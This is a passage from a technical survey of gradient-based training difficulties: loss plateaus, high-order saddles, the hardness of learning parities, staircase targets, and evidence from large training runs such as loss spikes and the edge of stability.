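L ≈ L₀ − c_β·β − c_δ·δ.

For sequences of length N, c_β is proportional to (log N)/N and c_δ to 1/N. With ten states and N = 256, c_δ is about 0.0001. The slope in δ arises because the next state in a random sequence is slightly more likely to equal the state just before the current one, so a little extra attention to that position improves the predictions. The plateau therefore slopes very gently towards the solution and is not a critical point.

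The slope is small partly because the first layer divides its attention evenly among N positions, so raising one score by a small amount δ changes that position's share by only about δ/N. Gibson and colleagues predicted that the plateau lasts for a time proportional to N/log N, which means that lengthening the sequences from 512 to 1,024 should make it last about 1.8 times as long. The prediction held when they used SGD to train the simplified network and a transformer that predicted only the last state of each sequence. Results with more elaborate optimisers and position encodings deviated from it.

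They also removed the regularity behind the slope in δ by redrawing the second-to-last state at random. δ grew in proportion to time on the original data, but in proportion to the square of time on the altered data, because it now depended on the growth of β. Both results agree with the theory and mean that training makes steady progress along the plateau and does not depend on a chance fluctuation.

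This account is compatible with the theorem of Varre and colleagues, since the slopes vanish as N grows. Whether such a plateau counts as a visit to a critical point depends on the length of the sequences. At any practical length, the escape time depends more on the size of the remaining slope than on the distance to the critical point.

A long plateau can also change the solution that training finds. If the training data contain only K different rules, the network can memorise them instead of learning the general method. Gibson and colleagues found that the network generalised when K was above about 94 and memorised when it was lower. Among 64 runs at that threshold, some found the general method early, and the others had not found it after 50,000 steps. Slowing the learning of attention to the previous state, without changing what the network could compute, roughly doubled the threshold.

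### Progress that the loss does not show

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied the internals of small transformers during plateaus on arithmetic and copying tasks. In their main task, the network reads 16 numbers and outputs the first one, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. They used a transformer with one single-head attention layer and trained it with Adam on new examples at every step.

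The loss barely fell between about steps 50 and 150, then dropped quickly. During the plateau, the network had already learned to copy the first number, the easy part of the task, but elsewhere it tended to repeat itself. Within roughly the first 50 steps, about 80% of its outputs came to equal the next output, and its internal representations of different positions became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95.

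Other tasks also had partial solutions. In multi-digit addition, the network first learned only the final carry. When it had to rearrange a sequence in a given order, it first produced the right numbers in the wrong order. The loss plateaued only briefly when the task was to reverse or copy a sequence, and not at all when the task was to repeat the first number 16 times.

The attention layer made progress while the loss stood still. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention that went to the positions needed for each answer. It rose gradually from near zero to about 0.8, and part of the rise took place on the plateau. Two kinds of intervention tested whether this slow learning caused the wait:

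- Multiplying the attention at the correct positions by 10 from the start sped up training. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the plateau.
- Giving the network the finished attention pattern and retraining only the later layers removed the plateau. Giving it the finished embeddings or the finished feed-forward layer did not.

These experiments show that attention is the bottleneck, but not that the network is near a saddle, because Gopalani and Hu measured neither the gradient nor the Hessian on the plateau. Some form of saddle is plausible, because the output of their attention layer contains a product of four weight matrices, which would grow as slowly as a chain of four weights if the starting weights were very small. But slow movement along a gentle slope, as in the work of Gibson and colleagues, would produce the same loss curve. Measuring the gradient on the plateau, or varying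 the scale of the starting weights, would help distinguish the two explanations.

The same internal signs appear early in the training of large language models. In Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights, the average similarity between representations started between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few steps, and many outputs repeated a single token. In the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to about 0.43 at step 600. Gopalani and Hu did not compare these changes with the models' loss curves, so it is unclear whether the loss plateaued at that stage.

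## Learning problems that defeat gradient descent without bad minima

Most of the plateaus in the previous section end after a practical number of steps. On some learning problems, though, plateaus lengthen so quickly as the number of input variables grows that training makes no useful progress, and bad minima need not be the cause. The standard example is *parity*, the problem of deciding whether an unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones.

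If we write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, the correct output is the product of the inputs in the hidden subset, which is −1 if the subset contains an odd number of original 1s and +1 otherwise. With d inputs there are 2ᵈ possible subsets.

Gradient-based training can fail to learn a parity even when the network can represent it and the data are sufficient to identify it. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) recall in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that a network with one hidden layer of k + 1 ReLU units can compute the parity of k bits exactly. About d examples are enough to identify which of the d input bits determine the parity, because each example gives one linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations quickly. But when Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained ReLU networks with 10d hidden units on random parities in *Failures of Gradient-Based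 Deep Learning*, the networks did no better than guessing once d reached about 30.

### Why the gradient hardly depends on the subset

Let f(x) be the network's output, y the correct output and g(x) the derivative of f with respect to one weight. With squared error, the argument has four steps.

1. The gradient for this weight is the average of (f(x) − y)·g(x). Only the average of y·g(x) depends on the hidden subset.
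2. That average is the correlation between g and the parity. Two different parities are uncorrelated, because their product is another parity, which is +1 as often as −1.
3. Since the 2ᵈ parities are mutually perpendicular, the squares of g's correlations with all of them add up to the average of g².
4. The average squared correlation is therefore the average of g² divided by 2ᵈ.

With three inputs, suppose g is +1 when at least two inputs are +1, and −1 otherwise. Its correlation is ½ with each single input, −½ with the product of all three and 0 with the other four parities. The squares of these eight correlations add up to 1, so their average is 1/8. With 30 inputs the average is 1/2³⁰, so a typical correlation is about 0.00003. An average over N examples has a random error of about 1/√N, so it takes around a billion examples to detect a correlation that small. With 48 inputs, a typical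 correlation is as small as the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a bound of this form for any architecture, so a wider or deeper network does not help. Momentum and Adam do not help either, since they only process the same gradients. Averaged over all subsets, the correct output is 0 for every input except the all-zeros input, so gradient descent moves almost as it would if the correct output were always 0.

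Michael Kearns turned this kind of argument into a general theorem in 1998. In his *statistical query* model, an algorithm chooses a bounded function of an example and receives the function's average, with an error of up to a tolerance τ. It never receives individual examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the counting argument behind the result: one query can correlate by more than τ with at most about 1/τ² parities, so the answer can be the same for all the others.

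If τ = 0.001, roughly the accuracy of an average over a million examples, each query tests at most a million subsets. With 100 inputs there are about 10³⁰ subsets, so finding some of them requires about 10²⁴ queries. Gradient descent on a network with a million weights makes a million queries per step and would need about 10¹⁸ steps.

### How far the hardness result reaches

The theorem allows worst-case errors in the answers, whereas minibatch noise is random. SGD on small batches also sees individual examples, and researchers have built very unnatural networks on which it carries out Gaussian elimination. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, stress that no theorem applies these lower bounds to SGD in general. They describe a problem where the bounds predict that SGD needs a number of examples polynomial in d, but it needs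 only about log d.

The bounds also concern the worst subset, so they don't show that the parity of *all* the inputs is hard, because an algorithm could have that single function built in. Shoshani and Shamir proved that it is hard for ReLU networks with one hidden layer that start from normally distributed weights and train with added noise. Such a network needs a number of steps exponential in k to make any real progress on a parity of k bits. The gradient depends on how strongly the parity correlates with whether a unit is active, and for random normal weights the average square of this correlation is below 6e^(−k/4), which is less than 10⁻¹⁰ for 100 bits.

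However, the starting weights matter. If every weight starts at +1 or −1, whether a unit is active depends only on how many inputs agree in sign with their weights. That number also determines the parity of all the inputs, so the correlation is only polynomially small. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) proved in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that networks started this way learn the full parity in a polynomial number of steps, while the same networks with normally distributed starting weights do not.

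### A model whose minima are harmless

None of these results describes the loss landscape. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought that neither spurious minima nor saddles caused the failures they studied, but they did not prove it. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, proved a good deal about both minima and saddles for one model.

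A *tree tensor network* generalises the deep linear network from a chain of matrices to a tree of tables whose entries are the weights. Each node uses its table to combine the vectors from the nodes below it, and its output is linear in each vector separately, as xy is linear in x for fixed y and in y for fixed x. If the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) stand for the bits 0 and 1, a node with a 2 × 2 × 2 table can compute any two-input logic gate. A tree of exclusive-or gates computes parity, so the statistical-query bound applies to these networks too.

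Furman and colleagues used the squared error averaged over all inputs, and assumed that some setting of the weights fits the target exactly. They call a setting *minimum-norm* if no setting that computes the same function has a smaller sum of squared weights. Their main theorem is that every minimum-norm local minimum is global. They also prove that at every other critical point, some link between two nodes carries fewer independent signals than it has room for. They checked both theorems in Lean.

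The proof of the main theorem shows what the way down looks like. At a minimum-norm critical point with a nonzero error, there is a connected group of N nodes with spare room on every link between them. Add a change of size t to every table in the group, using only the spare room. If some of the nodes stay as they were, the change has no effect on the output, because an unchanged node ignores whatever arrives through the spare room. If all N change together, the output moves by tᴺU, where U is a pattern chosen to reduce the current error R, and the loss changes by

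tᴺ⟨R, U⟩ + ½t²ᴺ‖U‖².

The first term is negative and dominates for small t, so the point is not a minimum, but the loss is flatter along this direction when the group is larger. The toy loss ½(abc − 1)² is the case N = 3.

The minimum-norm condition is less restrictive than it sounds. Gradient flow that starts at a minimum-norm point stays at such points, and weight decay pulls any other run towards them exponentially fast. Without the condition, spurious minima exist. Furman and colleagues construct one with three leaf nodes and a sum of squared weights of 14, although the same function needs only 8. Because of this excess, any small move towards the missing part of the target adds more error elsewhere than it removes. Still, from every non-optimal point, minimum-norm or not, a continuous path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever rising. The loss may stay constant at first, as it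 may on the paths out of the non-attracting regions described earlier.

### The saddle in the parity problem

For the parity of all n inputs, Furman and colleagues examine the point where every entry of every table is ½. They describe the network there as having "halfway" learned the target, although it gives both answers equal weight on every input. They prove that this point is a saddle of order at least n/2, whereas a strict saddle has order 1. Order at least n/2 means that within a distance r of the point, the loss falls by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1).

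The reason is that the n/2 bottom nodes read two bits each. As long as any of them, or the top node, still has equal entries, the output has no correlation with the parity. All n/2 + 1 nodes must therefore change before the loss can fall. Furman and colleagues suspect that the true order is n − 2, which would require all n − 1 nodes to change, and numerical checks with 4 and 8 inputs are consistent with this.

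For scale, a chain of n/2 + 1 weights like those in the previous section, all starting at 0.1, takes about 333 time units to escape for n = 8, 1.4 million for n = 16 and 67 trillion for n = 32.

This comparison is only an illustration, since Furman and colleagues do not prove an escape time or show that training comes near this saddle. They propose that flat saddles make parity hard to learn, and part of the evidence comes from ruling out the alternative. If all the saddles were strict, with downward curvature that was not tiny, perturbed gradient descent would leave them in a polynomial number of steps, and parity would be easy to learn.

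The hardness theorem also does not apply to the parity of all inputs, where the saddle occurs, because it concerns parities of an unknown subset and this is a single known function. The fixed-parity results above make hardness plausible in this case, but they concern ReLU networks.

The favourable landscape is also specific to the model. Spurious minima can return if the network cannot fit the target exactly, or if its links form a ring instead of a tree. The result therefore shows that gradient descent can fail to learn even when a model has no bad minima for any target it can fit, but it does not show that ordinary networks lack bad minima on parity.

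### Sparse parities and hidden progress

Parity becomes feasible to learn when the subset is small. With 30 inputs there are about a billion subsets, but only 27,405 of size four. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities of two, three or four bits among 10 to 30 inputs. For every combination of settings, at least one step size solved the problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. In almost all of these networks, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped abruptly.

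Runs from the same starting weights took similar times with different minibatches, so the starting weights determined the length of the plateau much more than the minibatch noise did. SGD also does not seem to find the answer by wandering randomly on the plateau, because a random search would sometimes succeed early, and none of a million runs did.

When a network learns a parity of k input bits, the gradient contains a small but steady signal about which bits matter. For a ReLU unit whose weights are all 1, the gradient for input i involves the parity multiplied by xᵢ. If xᵢ is one of the k bits, the two factors of xᵢ cancel and leave a product of k − 1 inputs. Otherwise, the result is a product of k + 1 inputs. Whether the unit is active correlates more strongly with the shorter product, so the weights on the k bits get a larger gradient. For 31 inputs and k = 4, the difference is on the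 order of 0.006, which takes about 30,000 examples to detect.

Barak and colleagues proved that a ReLU network learns from this difference when trained with special ±1 starting weights and very large batches. In their experiments, networks also learned with ordinary starting weights and batches of a single example, which the proof does not cover.

"Hidden Progress in Deep Learning" analyzes the whole plateau in a simpler network, which multiplies k weighted sums, each over its own group of d/k inputs. One input in each group is relevant to the label. Under gradient flow with all weights starting at 1, the irrelevant weights stay at 1 and the relevant ones follow dw/dt = wᵏ⁻¹, like a chain of k weights. The relevant weights have to grow to about √(d/k) to stand out. By then, only about (d/k)^(1−k/2) of the total time remains, which is 1% for groups of 100 inputs and k = 4. The error is at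 least 49% for nearly all of training, although the relevant weights are growing throughout.

Later work has mostly refined estimates of the resources needed to learn such problems. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), a variant of SGD that keeps only the signs of the gradient learns a parity of k bits from batches of about dᵏ⁻¹ examples, which matches the lower bound. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that plain SGD still stalls for a long time on problems with, for example, four relevant bits among 50, and that modifying the hidden layer's gradient avoids this. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) shows that the number of units is a poor guide to what a network can learn, because many units may behave almost identically. It derives a lower bound on how many effectively different units the network must start with.

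### Targets that can be learned in order

A parity gives no credit for finding part of the subset. Three of its four bits are as uncorrelated with the answer as any other three inputs. Many other targets do reward partial knowledge. Compare two functions of four hidden inputs among d:

- z₁z₂z₃z₄
- z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

The first is a parity, and the second is a *staircase*, in which a network can detect z₁ by itself, then use it to find z₂, and so on.

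In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) studied how wide networks with one hidden layer learn targets that depend on only a few of d random input bits. They proved that SGD can learn such a target from a number of examples proportional to d only if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. Almost all targets with such an order, apart from some symmetric ones, can be learned from that many examples.

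The same three researchers extended this in 2023. *SGD learning on neural networks* defines the *leap* of a target as the largest number of new inputs that any one term adds, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The staircase above has leap 1 and the parity has leap 4. The researchers conjecture that SGD with a new example at each step needs about d^max(leap−1, 1) steps, where d is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, and ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100 steps for the staircase and a million for the parity. Adding the single term z₁z₂ to the parity reduces its leap to 2 and the estimate to 100 steps.

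In this account, training moves from saddle to saddle, and the plateau at each saddle lasts longer the more inputs the network has to find at once. In an experiment with 100 inputs and a target function whose terms had 1, 5, 9 and 14 factors, the loss fell in stages, as expected. The proof covers only some targets, with normally distributed inputs and a modified form of SGD that trains one layer at a time. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists extending such exact results to the networks people use as an open problem.

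*Position* (2025) suggests that the structure of real tasks often lets networks avoid the worst case, and gives staircases as an example. This is plausible for images or text, where crude features already improve predictions, but measuring the leap of a real task would require knowing its target function. Barak and colleagues left open how often tasks such as language processing and writing programs contain subtasks that resemble parity.

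Premise 4 of the escape argument, that the pathologies do not matter in practice, therefore depends on the task as well as the network. If the first three premises held for every target, and the saddles curved downward strongly enough, noisy gradient descent would learn parity too. It does not, so these conditions hold for at most some targets. A successful run on photographs or text is evidence about targets of that kind.

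## What training runs of large networks show

Training records are the most direct evidence of how often gradient methods get stuck in large networks. A stuck run is easy to recognise when researchers know the lowest possible loss. Image classifiers usually have enough weights to fit every training image, so their lowest loss is close to zero, and a run that reaches that level cannot be stuck at a bad minimum or saddle point. Nobody knows the lowest reachable loss of a large language model, so the evidence for those models is less direct.

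### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random class. They then trained standard networks on these labels, with the same settings as for the true ones:

| Network | Weights | Training images classified "correctly" |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% |
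| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 1.65 million | 100% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.82% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 100% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 99.34% |

Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on random labels. Fitting these labels took longer than fitting the true ones, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, an Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted the settings for random labels, and thought that doing so would probably allow a perfect fit.

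These runs are strong evidence that such networks seldom reach a bad minimum when trained from ordinary starting weights, because random labels have no crude features that could make the task easy. But the CIFAR-10 networks had between 24 and 35 weights per image and only had to memorise a fixed set of examples, whereas the networks that failed on parity in the previous section had to find a rule that also holds for new inputs.

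In one case, AlexNet did not fit the random labels when Zhang and colleagues added weight decay. The network may not have got stuck, because weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, and weights large enough to fit every label may no longer minimize that loss.

### Similar results from different random starts

Researchers can compare training runs of a language model that start from different random weights. If training often ended in minima of very different quality, these runs would end at very different losses.

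*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Each run lasted 143,000 steps and had its own starting weights and arrangement of the training text. The runs at each size developed in much the same way. Only two of the 50 had a final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on any of four language tasks. Both were 410-million-weight models, and they were the only runs with sudden jumps in the loss.

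Other comparisons found a similarly small spread. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 0.008 in the final loss of a 300-million-weight model. The spread was almost as large when only the starting weights or only the order of the data varied, though each estimate comes from just five runs. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs had average test scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5.

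*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) compares three versions of a model with 1.6 billion weights, each trained on a different set of text for the last tenth of training. Their average scores differed by at most 0.2 points, but they shared the first 90% of training, so the comparison could not detect a bad local minimum or saddle point at that stage.

Networks with similar losses may also have learned different things. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights. Scores on several benchmarks varied widely even when only the starting weights differed, while perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, stayed fairly stable. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared separately trained models and found that the predictions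 of larger models became more alike again late in training, while those of small models never did.

The main weakness of these comparisons is that they cannot detect a shortfall that every run shares. In the six-point example of Holzmüller and Steinwart, nearly all sufficiently wide networks fail to get below a loss of 2, so their results agree closely even though they have failed. The small spread between language models therefore makes it unlikely that success depends on a lucky start, but it does not rule out a better solution that none of the runs reached.

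### The loss along a straight line

Researchers have also looked for obstacles by computing the loss between the start and end of a run. If w₀ contains the starting weights and w₁ the final ones, they compute

L((1 − α)w₀ + αw₁)

for values of α from 0 to 1. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, did this mainly for networks trained on MNIST. The loss fell smoothly along the line, without any barrier, and they concluded that such tasks are relatively easy to optimise.

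In *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, Frankle (2020) repeated the experiment with an MNIST network and three larger image classifiers, computing the test loss at 100 points along each line. The MNIST result was the same as before, but the larger networks gave different results. For VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the loss stayed close to its starting value for most of the line. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it did not fall at any measured point before the end.

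Frankle also measured the loss along straight lines from later points in training to the final weights. For the two CIFAR-10 networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-20, barriers of higher loss appeared on lines starting from about step 16 of 62,560. For ResNet-50, they appeared from about step 256 of 112,590. The barriers disappeared on lines starting after step 8,000 for VGG-16, 2,000 for ResNet-20 and 50,000 for ResNet-50.

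Training does not follow the line, so it does not have to climb a barrier found there. For example, the toy loss ½(ab − 1)² is zero at (a, b) = (2, ½) and (½, 2). Halfway between these points, at a = b = 1.25, the loss is 0.158, but it stays at zero along the curve ab = 1, which joins them. The missing barrier on MNIST is also weak evidence of an easy landscape. The optimiser and network design affect the shape of the loss along the line, and *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* (2021) advises against inferring the difficulty of a training problem from it.

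### Curvature and gradient where training stops

The second derivatives of the loss at the final weights can reveal whether a run has ended in a minimum. For a squared error of ½(f − y)² per example, the Hessian is the average over all examples of

∇f∇fᵀ + (f − y)∇²f.

Only the second term can contribute negative curvature, and it is multiplied by the network's error on the example, so negative curvature should fade as the network fits the data.

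Experiments support this. In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017), Sagun, Evci and colleagues continued training long after the loss had levelled off. Some negative Hessian eigenvalues remained, but they were orders of magnitude smaller than the largest positive ones. In *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019), the sum of the negative eigenvalues rose in proportion to the remaining training loss.

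The remaining downhill directions can still matter. Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019), in *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, trained a classifier with 3.3 million weights on MNIST and searched along individual Hessian eigenvectors for the step that lowered the loss most. The largest reductions in loss per direction were along eigenvectors with negative curvature. These available reductions did not shrink as training went on, so the optimiser was making poor use of them. Directions of positive curvature offered a larger total reduction because there were far more of them.

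In the same experiment, the best step size along a direction of negative curvature was unrelated to 1/|λ|, the step size that the saddle-free Newton method uses. The directions of negative curvature were also short-lived. The direction of strongest negative curvature at step 2,500 curved upward at many other times during the run. A run that stayed near one saddle would have kept the same directions of negative curvature, so this run was probably moving through regions of different curvature. Alain and colleagues caution that they studied one network with one optimiser.

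The size of the gradient also helps show whether training stops near a saddle, because the gradient is zero at a saddle. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) reports the size of the full-batch gradient during training. With good optimisers, it shrank on CIFAR-10 and for BERT, a language model. It hardly shrank for GPT-2, another language model, and it grew for an ImageNet classifier, although the loss kept improving in both cases. The GPT-2 and ImageNet runs were therefore not approaching a minimum or a saddle when they stopped.

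The largest model examined so far is an open OpenAI model with 120 billion weights. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated its Hessian eigenvalues and found very large negative ones. They computed the loss on a small set of Wikipedia text and did not know what data OpenAI had used for training. A model at a minimum of its training loss can still have downhill directions on other text, so they call the result only indicative.

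### Training without minibatch noise

If noise is what rescues training from saddles, networks should train badly without it. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, computing every gradient from all 50,000 images:

| Training method | Steps | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
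| Full batch, same number of passes through the data | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, ten times as many passes | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Also limiting the length of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Also penalising large gradients | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The run in the second row took 390 times fewer steps than SGD, so its result does not show that noise is essential. Adding simple random noise to the full-batch gradient did not raise the accuracy to SGD's level. One kind lowered it to 61.41%, and another raised it only to 79.25%.

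*Gradient clipping* shortens any gradient longer than a set length. With clipping, the full-batch runs reached about the same training loss as SGD. Their accuracy on new images still differed from SGD's, but this does not indicate that training was stuck. Geiping and colleagues removed the difference by using a larger learning rate and penalizing the squared length of the gradient computed on each small block of images. The penalty imitates a known side effect of SGD with large steps.

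These runs still contained some randomness, because the training images were randomly shifted and flipped. To remove it, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of every image in advance and trained on this fixed collection. Full-batch training reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same images.

Noise is therefore not necessary for this network to reach a low training loss. Any saddles on the way delayed the full-batch run by fewer than 3,000 steps, a small fraction of the steps SGD took. The experiment does not test whether noise would help a run that starts in a worse place.

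Language models are a harder test because plain SGD trains them poorly. One explanation was that minibatch gradients for text occasionally contain very large errors, which Adam handles better. *Noise Is Not the Main Factor* (Kunstner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by increasing the batch size up to the whole dataset. The researchers used two image tasks and three language tasks, with networks as large as a Transformer-XL language model and a pre-trained DistilBERT. They chose the best step size for each method and batch size, ran each setting three times and compared the training loss.

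On the language tasks, Adam's advantage over SGD was at least as large at full batch as with small batches. Adam made more progress per step with larger batches, while SGD's progress per step stayed about the same. Larger batches reduce minibatch noise, so SGD should have slowed down if the noise had been helping it past saddles, or sped up if the noise had been holding it back.

Something other than noise, possibly saddles, must therefore slow SGD on these tasks. At full batch, *sign descent* with momentum closed most of the gap to Adam. This method moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of its gradient, so like Muon on the toy network, it does not slow down where gradients are small. But sign descent would also help if the loss were much steeper in some weights than in others, and Kunstner and colleagues did not measure the curvature. Their full-batch runs were also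 short and, they note, may cover only the beginning of normal training.

### Why large steps make training oscillate

In full-batch training, the weights can move irregularly even without noise. As described in the section on momentum, gradient descent is unstable along a direction whose curvature exceeds 2/η. Along such a direction, the weights jump back and forth across the minimum, landing farther from it each time.

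Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that full-batch training usually reaches this limit. The largest Hessian eigenvalue tends to rise until it reaches 2/η. The weights then begin to oscillate and the loss jumps, but training does not diverge. The eigenvalue stays at or just above 2/η, and the loss goes up and down from step to step while still falling in the long run. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the *edge of stability*.

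In one run, a network with two hidden layers of 200 units learned 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a step size η of 0.01, so the limit was 200. About 215 steps after the eigenvalue crossed 200, the loss spiked and then resumed its fall. In a similar run, when the step size was cut from 2/200 to 2/300, the eigenvalue rose again until it reached the new limit of 300. With heavy-ball momentum β, the eigenvalue levelled off at the higher limit of (2 + 2β)/η.

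The toy loss ½(ab − 1)² shows how oscillation can correct itself. Its minima lie on the curve ab = 1, where the largest curvature is a² + b². Let r = ab − 1 be the error. One step of gradient descent changes the difference between the squared weights to

(a² − b²)(1 − η²r²).

So if ηr is small, every step with a nonzero error makes the two weights more equal in size, and more equal weights give a flatter minimum. With η = 0.5 the curvature limit is 4, and the minimum at a = 2, b = ½ has a curvature of 4.25. A run that starts close to this minimum oscillates more and more widely. The oscillations make the weights more equal until the run settles at a minimum with a curvature below 4.

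Large steps can therefore drive training out of narrow minima even without noise. They don't help in flat regions where a ReLU unit is off for every example, because the gradient there is zero. Steps small enough to avoid the oscillation make training slower. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps with a stable step size and 1,000 with a larger one. For a VGG network on CIFAR-10, the eigenvalue rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 under gradient flow, so staying below the limit throughout would require a step size under 0.0009.

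### Loss spikes in language models

Developers of language models mostly report sudden jumps in the loss, not runs that settle too high. The most detailed public record is *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes the training of six models. The team counted a spike whenever the loss rose more than five typical fluctuations above its recent median. It saved the weights every 250 steps. After a spike it usually resumed from the latest saved weights, and sometimes it *rolled back* to older ones:

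| Model | Steps | Spikes in the final run | Spikes in discarded stretches | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion weights | 0.6 million | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 1.1 million | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 1.1 million | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32 billion | 1.1 million | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36 billion | 1.1 million | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375 billion, first phase | 0.21 million | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 375 billion, second phase | 0.24 million | 71 | 38 | 11 |

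Most spikes were harmless. In the first phase of training the largest model, half of the spikes in the final run lasted four steps or fewer. Engineers had to intervene for the worst ones. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team resumed from step 199,500, but five of the six attempts that got as far as step 199,538 spiked there again. Only a rollback to step 196,000 got training past that point. New spikes then appeared about a thousand steps later, and the team resumed the run more than forty times from step 200,500 before a rollback to step 200,000 stopped them.

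After the deeper rollback, training passed the same steps without a spike, presumably on the same text, so the repeated spikes must have depended on the state of the weights or the optimiser, and not only on a bad batch of text. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with smaller models in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*. When they skipped the batches that triggered spikes and restored the optimiser's earlier state, this only delayed the spikes.

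One diagnosed cause of loss spikes resembles the edge of stability. Adam divides its steps by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. When gradients stay tiny for a while, this average shrinks by about 0.1% per step with the usual setting, so after 1,000 steps the effective step size has grown by about 65%. Eventually the steps become too large for the curvature, and the loss jumps. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) traces all seven spikes in the training of a 10-million-weight transformer to this mechanism. Giving older gradients less weight in the average reduced the spikes.

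The timing of spikes in the K2 models also suggests that large steps cause them. In five of the six models, the step size stayed at its peak throughout pre-training, and 43% to 67% of each model's spikes came in the first 40% of training. The step size of the smallest model shrank gradually, and 91% of its spikes came that early. The team suggests that the constant step size explains the late spikes. The step size also shrank in the team's previous model, described in *K2-V2* (2025), and the vast majority of its spikes came in the first 40% of training.

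Chen and colleagues diagnosed a slower failure, which they call a *time-bomb spike*. The run looks healthy for most of training, then the loss starts to rise and never recovers. It develops in four steps:

1. The last layer of a language model gives each possible next token a score. The model turns these scores into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores.
2. The gradients of the last layer's weights cancel when summed over all tokens, so plain gradient descent leaves the average score unaffected by that layer's updates. Adam rescales the gradients of different tokens differently, which breaks the cancellation and lets the average drift.
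3. In exact arithmetic this drift would be harmless, because adding the same number to every score changes no probability.
4. Computers often store the scores in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which can represent only every second whole number between 256 and 512. Scores of 3.25 and 3.75 give one token 1.65 times the probability of the other. If both scores drift up by 300, they both round to 304, and the two tokens become equally likely.

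To test this account, Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million weights at a high learning rate and changed only the precision of the last layer. The lowest-precision model failed first, the mixed-precision model failed later, and the 32-bit model stayed stable, although its scores grew too. Training the last layer with SGD and momentum instead of Adam also prevented the failure. So did other known remedies, all of which reduced the rounding error.

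Failures of this kind can leave a run at a high loss without involving a spurious minimum or a saddle. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports sudden jumps in the loss when large models were trained on chemical data. Unless somebody intervened, the loss did not recover and the run continued without converging. The jumps did not occur in models with fewer than ten layers, and they came earlier with smaller batches. A much smaller learning rate prevented them but led to a higher final loss. Two other changes stabilised training, but the paper does not establish what kind of region the failed runs ended up in.

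### Gaps in the record

The test that works for image classifiers fails for language models, because they train on too much text to memorise. The 375-billion-weight model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, about 40 per weight, while the networks that fitted random labels had at least 24 weights per image. The language model's lowest possible loss depends on how predictable the text is and on what the network can represent, and nobody knows either. Researchers therefore cannot calculate how much of the loss more training would remove and how much would remain, which is the split that Sun and colleagues propose.

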